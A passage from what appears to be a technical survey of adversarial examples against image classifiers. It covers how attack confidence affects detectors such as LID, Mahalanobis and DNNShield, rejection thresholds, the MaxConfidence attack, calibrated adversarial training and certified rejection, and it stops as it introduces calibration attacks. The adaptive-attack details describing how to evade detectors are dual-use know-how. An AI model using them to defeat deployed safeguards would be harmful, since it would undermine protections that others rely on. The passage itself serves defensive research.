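Lu and colleagues were surprised that training one detector on examples from all five κ values made it worse overall. They write that this "ruins" the detector's performance, but on CIFAR-10 only detection at low κ suffered. The detection rate fell from 89% to 45% at κ = 0 and stayed about the same from κ = 20 upwards.

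Lu's group also made adversarial examples on a different network and tested whether they fooled the original network and its detector. In the next table, "flagged" is the share of all transferred images that the detector caught, whether or not they fooled the classifier. "Missed errors" are images that fooled the classifier and got past the detector, which is what an attacker wants. All figures are percentages.

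| Attack | κ | Digits: flagged | Digits: misclassified | Digits: missed errors | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: misclassified | CIFAR-10: missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 39 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 35 | 42 | 29 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 30 | 38 | 77 | 51 | 17 | 12 | 7 |
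| Carlini and Wagner | 40 | 36 | 95 | 61 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| EAD | 0 | 38 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| EAD | 10 | 47 | 35 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| EAD | 20 | 36 | 71 | 48 | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| EAD | 30 | 29 | 92 | 66 | 21 | 23 | 14 |
| EAD | 40 | 31 | 98 | 68 | 23 | 31 | 19 |

On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack got about 1% of images past both the classifier and the detector with κ at 0, and 61% with κ at 40. Most of that increase came from transfer, with many more images fooling the classifier at higher κ. At every κ from 10 upwards, the detector caught between 28% and 51% of the images that fooled the classifier, with no steady decline as κ rose.

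### When confident examples are the easiest to catch

Pushing an image far past the decision boundary can also make it detectable. For example, a check on the raw logits would flag the images that Ozbulak and colleagues pushed too far. Lorenz and colleagues found that images made by AutoAttack were easy to detect, and most of its component attacks use a fixed perturbation budget. Neither attack was designed to evade detection.

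Yang's group tested four detectors on low-confidence, mixed and high-confidence examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack, using a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. They set κ to 0 for the low-confidence examples and 50 for the high-confidence ones. For the mixed set, they drew κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, which made the network about as confident on the adversarial images as on clean ones. They trained the detectors on mixed examples only. The table shows the percentage caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

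| Detector | Low confidence | Mixed confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with an uncertainty estimate | 9 | 17 | 59 |
| LID | 6 | 6 | 43 |
| Mahalanobis | 10 | 14 | 90 |
| ML-LOO | 21 | 42 | 94 |

All four detectors did best on the high-confidence examples. The two studies nearly agree on LID, although their results seem to conflict overall. Lu and colleagues caught 40% with it at κ = 40, and Yang and colleagues caught 43% at κ = 50. Mahalanobis distance and ML-LOO, however, caught at least 90% of the same images. Poor detection at high κ therefore seems to be a weakness of LID that other detectors need not share.

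ML-LOO succeeds partly because Yang's group extended it to handle confident examples. Their first version looked only at the final probability, and it too had trouble when confidence varied. One likely reason is that softmax is nearly flat when a class leads by a wide margin, so removing a pixel hardly changes the probability. The extended version also measures how each pixel affects neurons in the middle layers. An altered image's representation starts close to the original's and moves further away with each layer, so the researchers expected the middle layers to show signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the output.

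The low-confidence column is more surprising because these examples are normally easy to catch. When Yang's group trained the detectors on ordinary Carlini and Wagner examples, LID caught 98% of them, Mahalanobis 95% and ML-LOO 98%. After training on mixed examples, the same detectors caught 6%, 10% and 21% of the low-confidence images.

Low-confidence and high-confidence examples may differ from clean images in opposite directions. Logistic regression draws a single boundary, so if clean images lie in the middle, it can't separate them from both groups. The AUC for LID supports this explanation. After mixed training, it was 82% on high-confidence examples but 45% on low-confidence ones, so the detector tended to rate clean images as slightly more suspicious than low-confidence adversarial ones. The same problem could explain why training on all five κ values hurt detection in Lu's experiment.

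Detectors trained on examples near the decision boundary can also miss examples farther past it. Yang's group tested detectors trained on Carlini and Wagner examples against other attacks. LID, Mahalanobis and ML-LOO caught at least 91% of the examples from DeepFool and two other attacks that search for small changes, but only 14% to 22% of those from the single-step fast gradient sign method. ML-LOO caught 99% of the single-step examples when it was trained on them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the detectors can cope with unknown attacks, but their results support this only for attacks that resemble the training examples.

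### Are examples that match clean confidence the hardest to catch?

An attacker could avoid both extremes by aiming for the confidence the network normally has in clean images. The mixed set approximates this, and it was the hardest to catch when each detector was trained and tested on the same kind of example. LID caught 98% of ordinary Carlini and Wagner examples but only 6% of mixed ones. Mahalanobis caught 95% and 14%, and ML-LOO caught 98% and 42%.

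Detection rates also fell for projected gradient descent, but by less. When the researchers trained and tested on its ordinary examples, LID caught 85%, Mahalanobis 86% and ML-LOO 98%. When they varied the budget between 1/255 and 8/255 to mix the confidence levels, the three detectors caught 36%, 45% and 77%.

But the mixed sets were also more varied than the others. A detector might fail on them because no single boundary fits every example, even if each confidence level would be easy to detect on its own. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing κ. Detection of Carlini and Wagner examples on handwritten digits was lowest at κ = 30 and higher on either side, as one would expect if that value came closest to clean confidence. On CIFAR-10, detection fell and stayed low as κ increased. They did not compare κ with the margins of clean images, so their results are inconclusive.

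Which examples a detector catches also depends on its training data. A detector trained on the mixed set did even worse on low-confidence examples than on mixed ones, so matching clean confidence is not always the attacker's best choice. It is probably the safest choice for an attacker who doesn't know how the defender trained the detector.

### Adding more noise when the model is more confident

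In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) examined why randomised inference misses confident errors. Small random errors in the calculations, like noise in the image itself, rarely change the label of an image far from the decision boundary. More noise would catch more confident errors, but it would also disturb clean images. When the researchers injected enough noise to catch most adversarial examples, the false-alarm rate rose to 80%.

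DNNShield adjusts the noise to the model's confidence. It classifies the image normally, then runs the network again with some weights removed at random. The more confident the first classification, the more weights DNNShield removes. A genuine image that the network classifies confidently can usually tolerate the extra noise. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities and flags the image if the total is large. If the total is neither clearly high nor clearly low, it repeats the noisy run, up to a limit of four or eight runs, and averages the results. If the result is still unclear, it treats the image as harmless.

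The next table gives detection rates for oblivious Carlini and Wagner attacks on ImageNet photos. Feature squeezing is an earlier defence that simplifies the image and checks how much the output changes. Both methods had false-alarm rates of 6% or less.

| Network | κ | Feature squeezing | DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10 | 84% | 91% |
| VGG-16 | 70 | 6% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 89% | 100% |
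| ResNet-50 | 140 | 48% | 89% |

The networks' average confidence in the wrong class was 100.0% in all four rows, but on VGG-16 the success rate of feature squeezing fell from 84% to 6% as κ rose. The defender could not have seen this from the confidence score, because softmax had already levelled off. Samavatian and colleagues measure confidence by how many standard deviations the top logit is above the average logit, which still distinguishes such images. Raising κ also changed the images more (the L2 distance on VGG-16 rose from 1.7 to 7.4), so the margin may not be the only reason feature squeezing failed.

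### Intercepted features

In collaborative inference, a small device such as a camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) presents a detector for attackers who intercept and alter these activations without changing the image. The attackers aim to cause a high-confidence error that passes any threshold on the server.

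The attacker first collects activations and trains a variational autoencoder on them. This is a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it. The attacker then blends the code of an intercepted signal with a different code:

new code = (1 − ν) × original code + ν × target code

and sends the server the activations reconstructed from the new code. Larger values of ν generally make the attack more successful. Yousefi and Debroy tested their detector only against strong versions, with ν above 0.6, and describe this attacker as maximising wrong confidence. The attacker can't see the model or its scores, though, so the method pursues high confidence only indirectly. It is also an oblivious attack, because the attacker cannot see or query the detector.

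The detector has its own autoencoder, trained only on genuine activations. It checks how badly the autoencoder reconstructs a signal and how unusual the signal's code is. Transmission noise can make a genuine signal look suspicious in both respects. In a preliminary test, noise raised the false-alarm rate of one such detector from 0.4% to 30%. Yousefi and Debroy therefore add two measures that describe how noise typically affects the reconstruction. In a final step, the detector draws a boundary around the genuine signals. Since it never trains on adversarial examples, the defender doesn't have to guess how confident the errors an attacker causes will be.

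The detector's AUC reached 80% to 90% for several combinations of network and layer. Detection became harder when the device ran more of the layers before transmitting, because the altered activations looked more like genuine ones. Attacks at those deeper layers were generally more successful and produced more confident errors, especially on AlexNet and VGG-19. Under heavy noise, the detector did little better than guessing.

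### Attacks aimed at the detector

An adaptive attack usually optimises an image so that the model gets it wrong and the detector accepts it. Ma's group tried this against LID by penalising high LID values, and reported that the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that this result was misleading because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves, so moving it relative to its current neighbours doesn't reliably lower its LID. The attack also had no limit on distance, so its failure almost certainly means that the optimisation got stuck. A simpler high-confidence attack that ignored the detector fooled it 97% of the time.

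That diagnosis is relevant to DNNShield, which Samavatian's group also tested against attackers who knew its design. These attackers picked a genuine image from the target class and tried to match the network's output probabilities for that image, so that the adversarial image would react to noise as a genuine one does. DNNShield caught at least 99% of the examples at the two lowest weights that the researchers assigned to this matching in the attack. At the highest weight, it caught 81% on VGG-16 and 39% on ResNet-50.

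This is the most direct evidence that imitating clean outputs helps an attacker, but raising the weight to its highest setting made the change to the image four to five times larger and clearly visible. The attack also fooled the undefended networks only 58% of the time on VGG-16 and 31% on ResNet-50. Because the attack had no limit on distance, those low rates suggest that the search was getting stuck, as it had with LID, and a better attack might succeed more often. Samavatian and colleagues also tried attacks that simulated DNNShield's random noise, but these did not converge, which is weak evidence of security because the search may have been at fault there too.

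Another approach is to train the classifier in a way that makes detectors harder to evade. Pang and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had evaded kernel density and several other detectors with adaptive attacks. The training method Pang's group propose encourages the network to spread the leftover probability evenly over the wrong classes. A clean photo of a cat might then get 91% for "cat" and 1% for each of nine other classes. An image that has just crossed the boundary might get 51% for the wrong class, 48% for the true class and 1% shared among the remaining eight. To match the pattern of a clean image, the attacker has to lower the true class to the level of the others, which generally takes a larger change. Pang's group report that white-box attackers could still evade their combination of this training and kernel density, but only with noise that a person would easily notice.

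In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked every detector they compared through its own score. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, every successful adversarial example got past a simplified Mahalanobis detector, and 98% got past a logistic detector that uses activations. Scores based on the model's outputs did no better.

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of only 0.55% on these images, which means it would rate a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image in only about 1 of 180 pairs. The attack made the images look more typical of the wrong class than genuine images of that class usually do. A detector that also flagged unusually typical images might catch some of them, but an attacker who knew about this check could aim for an ordinary score instead.

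Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack repeatedly generates images that fool the classifier and are hard for the current verifier to classify, and the verifier learns to give them their true labels. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the class the classifier chose. The threshold is set so that the system wrongly rejects about 5% of clean images.

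Adaptive attacks within the same budget got past the verifier 57% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 51% on STL-10, a set of larger photos. The other detectors did much worse. Without the adversarial training, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded. When the researchers refined AutoAttack images against the verifier, 57% got through on CIFAR-10. Lorenz's finding that AutoAttack images are easy to detect is therefore weak evidence about images that an attacker has adjusted to the detector.

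Vashagh and Razavi-Far had trained the verifier only against changes limited by L∞ distance. When they switched to a Carlini and Wagner-style attack with an L2 budget of 3, about 96% of the successful examples got past it on CIFAR-10, compared with 38% on STL-10. The budget was six times the one RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, so its size may explain some of the verifier's failures. The same budget is also weaker on a larger image because it is spread over more pixels.

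## Rejecting low-confidence predictions, and attacks made to pass the threshold

A system can defend itself against adversarial examples by acting on a prediction only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it passes the case to a person, another sensor or a slower check. Unlike detectors that examine a network's features, this defence needs only the probabilities the classifier already produces. It works well against images that have barely crossed the decision boundary, but an attacker who knows about the threshold can aim for a wrong prediction with a score high enough to pass it.

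### Scoring a system that can decline

A system that rejects every image never makes a mistake, so the error rate alone can't show whether a threshold is good. Raising the threshold reduces how often an attacker can make the system accept a wrong answer, but it also reduces how often the system accepts unaltered images and classifies them correctly. In 2018, Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed plotting these two rates against each other as the threshold varies.

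The earlier linear classifier shows how much this trade-off curve depends on the attack. Its four images have true-class scores of 2, 4, 7 and 12, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 2.

| Threshold | Clean images accepted | Accepted errors, minimal-distance attack | Accepted errors, confidence-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
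| 0.9999 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.9 rejects the errors produced by the minimal-distance attack, which have barely more than 50% confidence, along with one of the four clean images. The confidence-maximising attack gets three errors past the same threshold. To stop them all, the defender has to raise the threshold to 0.9999, and the system then rejects three of the four clean images. A tester who ran only the minimal-distance attack would not discover that so many clean images have to be rejected.

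Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, reduce the curve to a single number. They set the threshold using clean images alone, so that at least 99% of those the model classifies correctly will pass. They then calculate

error with rejection = (images with an accepted, wrongly classified version within the budget) / (images with any accepted version within the budget)

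Suppose 90 of 100 images have some permitted version that passes the threshold, and 27 have one that passes with the wrong label. The error with rejection is 27/90, or 30%. With the threshold at zero, every image passes, so the formula gives the ordinary error rate under attack. The formula does not count a different kind of harm, in which an attacker causes the system to reject images it would have labelled correctly.

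### One attack for each wrong class

MaxConfidence, an attack by Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot on systems that reject low-confidence predictions, runs a separate targeted attack for each wrong class and keeps the result with the highest confidence. A ten-class problem requires nine attacks per image. An ordinary untargeted attack can end with two wrong classes at 50% confidence each, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject that prediction.

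If each of the nine searches finds its true maximum, no other attack within the budget can do better at any threshold, because a threshold that rejects the most confident error also rejects all the less confident ones. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the threshold, and a tester can draw the whole trade-off curve from one run.

For linear models with a softmax output, the searches can be exact. The logarithm of a class's probability is

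log p_k = z_k − log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The first term is linear in the pixels, and the second subtracts a convex function, so the whole expression is concave: it curves downwards and has no peaks below the highest one. A search that keeps climbing will therefore reach the highest point if the permitted changes form a convex set, as they do under an L2 or L∞ limit. An untargeted attack can still end at a lower peak, as in the one-dimensional example from Gowal's group. On deep networks, neither kind of attack is guaranteed to find the highest point.

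Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot found that simple defences with a confidence threshold did well on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10. They took this as another reason to stop using handwritten digits to judge defences.

An attacker with limited computing time can also use the threshold to decide which images to work on. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for combining several attacks, recommends working on the images whose wrong answers don't yet pass the threshold. Once an error passes, raising its confidence further doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold should keep the more confident of any two errors.

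### How adversarial training affects confident errors

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images with their correct labels, should reduce confident errors more than unconfident ones. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this with a property called (p, q, δ)-separation. A model has this property if at most a fraction q of images have a version within distance δ that the model misclassifies with confidence of at least p. The definition allows any number of errors with confidence below p.

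The link to adversarial training takes two steps. If a wrong class has probability p or more, the true class has at most 1 − p, so the cross-entropy loss is at least −log(1 − p). Now let R be the average, over all images, of the highest loss within the budget, which is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise. Since losses are never negative, only a limited share of images can have a very high one:

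share of images with a wrong answer at confidence p or more ≤ R / −log(1 − p)

If R is 0.5, the bound is 72% for p = 0.5, 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99. A model that has learned only moderately well may still make many errors, but few of them can be very confident. The bound is weak when R is large. If R is 2, it allows errors with at least 90% confidence on up to 87% of images.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on Madry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and an ordinarily trained version of it. With an L∞ budget of 0.03, their attack made the adversarially trained network misclassify 26 of 300 images with at least 90% confidence, compared with 277 of 300 for the ordinary network. Grabinski and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarially trained networks were much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on unaltered images.

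Wu and colleagues then measured how well a threshold works. They took 1,000 images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly, ran a targeted attack on each image for every wrong class, and kept the error with the highest confidence. The table shows the percentage of images for which the system would accept that error.

| L∞ budget | No threshold | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
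|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.015 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.020 | 21.7 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.030 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 16.0 |

At the smallest budget, a threshold of 0.90 removed four-fifths of the errors. At a budget of 0.030, close to the one used in training, it removed about a seventh. A threshold of 0.99 removed more than half at that budget, but it also rejected about a quarter of the clean images. On the ordinary network, a threshold gave almost no protection even at the smallest budget. The attack succeeded on 99.3% of images, and 98.9% had an error that passed the 0.99 threshold.

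The two experiments give different rates of confident errors. From the first, Wu's group estimated that at most 18.7% of images had a wrong answer with 90% confidence within the full budget. The second experiment found such answers for 29.7% of images, even though it excluded those the network already got wrong. The first estimate counted an image as safe whenever one particular attack failed on it, and the attack in the second experiment was evidently stronger.

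Wu and colleagues also tried to correct low-confidence answers instead of rejecting them. Their method searches the neighbourhood of an input for the point where the network is most confident, and uses the network's label for that point. At a budget of 0.010, it recovered the correct label for 94 of the 352 altered images that the network had got wrong, but mislabelled 27 of the 8,648 altered images that the network had got right.

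They suspected that standard adversarial training is too strict at large budgets, because it requires the correct label throughout a region that also contains nearly random noise. They suggested requiring correct, confident answers only close to each training image and encouraging low confidence further out.

### Training a network to be unsure

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method that Stutz and colleagues developed, follows much the same idea. Each training step goes as follows:

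1. Take a batch of images and leave half of them unaltered.
2. Alter each image in the other half, within an L∞ budget ε, to raise the highest wrong-class probability as far as possible.
3. Compute a weight λ = (1 − min(1, size of the change / ε))^10, which is 1 for an unaltered image and 0 for a change that uses the full budget.
4. Set the target probabilities for the altered image by giving λ to the true class and dividing the remaining 1 − λ equally among all the classes.
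5. Update the network to match these targets on the altered images and the correct labels on the unaltered ones.

The tenth power makes the weight λ fall quickly as the change to the image grows. With ten classes and a budget of 0.03, an attack that changes the pixels by at most 0.003 gives a λ of 0.35, so the target is 41% for the true class and 6.5% for each of the others. At a change of 0.015, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost 10% for every class. The network therefore learns to give low confidence on images that a person would still recognise easily. This assumes that real users will rarely submit images that look like the result of an attack.

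Standard adversarial training requires high confidence in the true class everywhere within the budget but doesn't constrain predictions beyond it. Stutz's group suspect that this is why such networks fail as soon as an attacker uses a larger budget or another distance measure. Extending high confidence into regions where the correct label is unknown makes little sense, whereas low confidence is reasonable almost anywhere.

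Their method can also avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose two genuine inputs with different labels lie exactly ε apart. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to give each point both labels, so it must misclassify one of them. Confidence-calibrated training gives the correct label full weight at each point, and teaches the network only to have low confidence when one point is a perturbed version of the other. Stutz's group prove that the network can classify both correctly if λ is small enough at that distance. In their CIFAR-10 tests without rejection, the clean error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

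#### Attacks that maximise confidence at test time

Testing a network trained this way requires an attack that seeks high-confidence errors, since cross-entropy attacks may find only errors that the threshold rejects. Stutz and colleagues used projected gradient descent to raise the highest wrong-class probability. Unlike MaxConfidence, this attack targets whichever wrong class is most probable at each step, so it needs less computation but may miss the class that could reach the highest confidence. They added momentum and a backtracking rule, which keeps a step only if confidence rises and otherwise reduces the step size. Each run took 1,000 steps, with ten runs starting from random points and one from the unaltered image.

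Starting the attack from the unaltered image was effective. One probable reason is that the network's output is almost flat near the edge of the budget, where training pushed every class towards the same probability. An attack that starts from a random point may begin in this region and have little gradient to follow.

Stutz's group ran seven kinds of attack for each distance measure, most of them designed to produce confident errors, and kept the most confident error for each image. The next table gives the error with rejection, in per cent. "Standard" is adversarial training in which half the images are clean, and "calibrated" is the group's own method. Both networks could reject images. Their training used only L∞ changes, up to 0.3 for the digits and 0.03 for the other two datasets.

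| Attack at test time | Digits: standard | Digits: calibrated | House numbers: standard | House numbers: calibrated | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, training budget | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, larger budget | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
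| L0 (a few pixels) | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Any change to a thin border | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The benefit is mostly against attacks not used in training. On CIFAR-10 at the training budget, standard adversarial training did slightly better, and a larger network trained with another method, TRADES, had an error of only 43.5%. Neither network in the table was useful on CIFAR-10 when the L∞ budget was doubled. But the calibrated network roughly halved the error against L2 changes, even with an L2 budget of 2, four times the one RobustBench uses.

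The method also rejected noise images. Galloway's group found that adversarially trained networks classified such images with complete confidence. Stutz's group altered noise images within the L∞ budget to raise the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with standard adversarial training accepted 75% of the resulting images, while the calibrated network accepted none.

LID and the Mahalanobis detector did worse than the calibrated network against almost every attack on the house numbers and CIFAR-10, although the attacks targeted only the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, at the perturbation budget used in training, the error was 99% for LID and 94% for the Mahalanobis detector.

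The errors for the calibrated network could still be underestimates. On house numbers, the best single run reached an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together reached 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The calibrated network is harder to attack, as Stutz and colleagues conclude, but because each run misses so many errors that other runs find, further runs or a better attack would probably find more.

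### A threshold with a guarantee

A defender could avoid relying on particular attacks by proving that no error within the budget can pass the threshold. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this using the gap between the two highest scores, called the lead here, and a limit on how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input an L2 distance d never moves its list of scores by more than L × d.

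Before an attack, the true class is ahead of the eventual wrong class by at least the clean image's lead. Afterwards, the wrong class is ahead by at least the altered image's lead. The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two leads, and the Lipschitz constant limits that change:

lead of the altered image + lead of the clean image ≤ √2 × L × ε

A deployed system doesn't have the clean image, but the clean lead can't be negative. If the system rejects every input with a lead of √2 × L × ε or less, it rejects every adversarial example within the budget, whatever method the attacker used.

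In the linear example, the difference between the two scores changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, so with an attack budget of 1 the system must reject any prediction with a lead of 5 or less. The attacker can produce wrong answers with leads of 3 and 1, and the system rejects both. It also rejects the clean images with leads of 2 and 4, the only two the attacker could have altered successfully, so the guarantee comes from refusing to classify every image on which the system was vulnerable.

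#### False alarms on real networks

On SortNet, a network designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, the rule caught every adversarial example on CIFAR-10, but it also rejected 10.5% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1. Rejecting images using SortNet's own robustness certificate gave more false alarms (22%, 86% and 100%). Both rules reject an image if its lead is too small for the budget, so the difference presumably comes from how tightly each calculates the limit.

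For most networks, nobody knows a useful value of L. Zhang and Zhu's group therefore estimate one from each input. The system attacks the input itself for up to ten steps within the budget and measures how far the lead of the predicted class falls. In their simpler detector, most of the formula then cancels. The estimate of √2 × L × ε is just the lead before this attack minus the lead after it, and the system rejects the input if

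lead before + lead after ≤ lead before − lead after

The detector rejects an input exactly when its own short attack leaves the lead at zero or below, meaning that the attack has produced a tie or changed the label.

That explains why it catches so many adversarial examples. The original image has a different label and lies within the budget, so there is always a label change for the search to find. It also suggests that the detector will reject about as many clean images as an attacker could fool the classifier with. The results on VGG-16, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bear this out:

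| L2 budget | Clean images rejected | Success rate of an attack on the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 26.1% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 98.5% |

A second detector also moves the input to a nearby point where the lead is largest and uses that point in its estimate. Its false-alarm rates on this network were similar to the first detector's. Adversarial training helped because it left fewer images whose predicted class an attack could change. At a budget of 0.5, it reduced the second detector's false alarms from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught more than 99% of adversarial examples.

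#### The adaptive test

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that maximised the wrong class's lead, the natural way to beat a rule that rejects predictions with small leads. The detectors caught every resulting error on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the simpler detector caught 87.4% of errors at a budget of 0.1, compared with 99.5% for a standard attack. At any budget, at most 2.8% of images fooled the classifier and went undetected by the simpler detector, and at most 0.9% did so with the other detector.

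These are good results, but the attack targeted the theoretical rule more than the detector as implemented. The detector fails if its ten-step search cannot reach another label. An attacker could look for images where the gradient misleads that search, and the test did not include such an attack.

The confident errors also weakened the guarantee. On an ordinary network, the guarantee holds for an adversarial example only if the estimated slope is at least as steep as the one needed to connect that example to its original. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 76% of errors from a standard attack met this condition for the simpler detector, but only 9% of those from the lead-maximising attack did. Repeating the search and keeping the steepest estimate raised the 9% to 98%, but also caused some extra false alarms. Checking the condition requires the original image, which researchers have in an experiment.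 A deployed system lacks it, so its users can't identify which rejections the guarantee covers.

### Robust networks that rank their errors badly

Adversarial training reduces the number of images an attacker can flip, but the remaining errors do not necessarily become easier to reject. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six existing methods of adversarial training with one of their own. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of acceptance. It depends on the error rate and on how well the uncertainty score ranks errors:

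AUGRC = (1 − AUC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

The table gives results for a large CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, and is calculated here from the other two columns. TRADES and IKL-AT train a network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC (lower is better) | Implied AUC |
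|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 98% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8% | 93% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 93% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.4% | 10.7% | 97% |

TRADES made the network slightly harder to fool than standard training, but the overall result with rejection was worse because more of the remaining errors had high confidence. With IKL-AT, confidence scores separated errors from correct predictions about as poorly as with TRADES, but the network made so many fewer errors that its overall result was better than with standard training. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show either effect.

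The fourth method, proposed by Sournac's group, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the sum of the results gives the class probabilities. Results of 9, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 90, 20 and 10, but the second set represents far more evidence. During training, an attack searches for the change to the image that most distorts these amounts (on a logarithmic scale), and the network learns to keep them stable. The system rejects an image if its class probabilities are too evenly spread.

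In the tests by Sournac and colleagues, uncertainty still partly separated right answers from wrong ones under attack, although they write that it no longer does. An AUC of 93% or more means that wrong answers usually had higher uncertainty than right ones. In one set of tests, their own network's uncertainty separated the two better under AutoAttack (96%) than on clean images (84%). The problem was errors among the most certain predictions. With three strong existing methods, a system under attack could accept only 18% to 26% of inputs before more than 5% of its accepted answers were wrong.

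The ranking also depends heavily on the attack. In supplementary tests, Sournac's group used 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which fooled the IKL-AT network less often than AutoAttack did, by about 4 percentage points. But the AUGRC rose from 12.1% to 14.1%, which implies that the AUC fell from about 90% to about 75%. One likely reason is that AutoAttack returns the original image if none of its attacks succeeds, so the right answers keep their normal confidence. Projected gradient descent alters every image and lowers the network's confidence in many answers that it still gets right.

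Evidential training also did best in this harsher test, but its lead shrank to 0.3 percentage points, with an AUGRC of 13.1% compared with 13.4% for TRADES combined with a method that also perturbs the network's weights. None of the attacks was designed to make wrong answers look certain, so the results do not show how evidential training would perform against MaxConfidence.

### When an attack makes a model more certain

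Attacks that aim only to change the predicted label can raise or lower a model's uncertainty. They made the RBF network in the early digit experiments far less confident. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) often saw the reverse with CLIP in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it was never trained to label. On CIFAR-10, with L∞ changes of at most 1/255, AutoAttack and a Carlini and Wagner attack made its predictions less accurate and less uncertain than on clean images. The trend was the same on several other datasets.

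For a model that behaves this way, a threshold may do more harm than good, because it rejects clean images more readily than altered ones. The way the attacks work helps explain the fall in uncertainty. Both can keep changing an image after its label has flipped. CLIP is often unsure about clean images because several descriptions fit them, so an attack that pushes one wrong description well ahead of the rest can easily leave the model more certain than before.

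Lu, Tao and colleagues correct this by fine-tuning the part of CLIP that processes images. They convert the similarity between an image and each description into an amount of evidence, much as in evidential adversarial training. They train the network to give an altered image the correct label and to match the evidence that the original CLIP model produced for the clean image. Matching the evidence preserves its overall strength, which softmax discards.

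After fine-tuning, uncertainty on CIFAR-10 was higher for altered images than for clean ones. Average accuracy under AutoAttack across 16 datasets rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. The attacks in these tests again aimed to change the label. A rejection threshold on this model would have to withstand a different attack, because an attacker who knew that the system rejected uncertain answers would have a reason to maximise the evidence for one wrong description.

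## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the answer alone

A calibration attack alters an input so that the model's confidence changes but its predicted class does not. If a system acts only on confident answers, the attacker can make it reject a correct answer by lowering the confidence, or accept a wrong one by raising it. The altered inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they cause no new misclassifications.

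### Two objectives and one constraint

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, define two basic attacks. Let p_k be the probability of the class k that the model predicts for the original image. The attacker minimises one of these quantities:

underconfidence: p_k − highest probability of any other class

overconfidence: 1 − p_k

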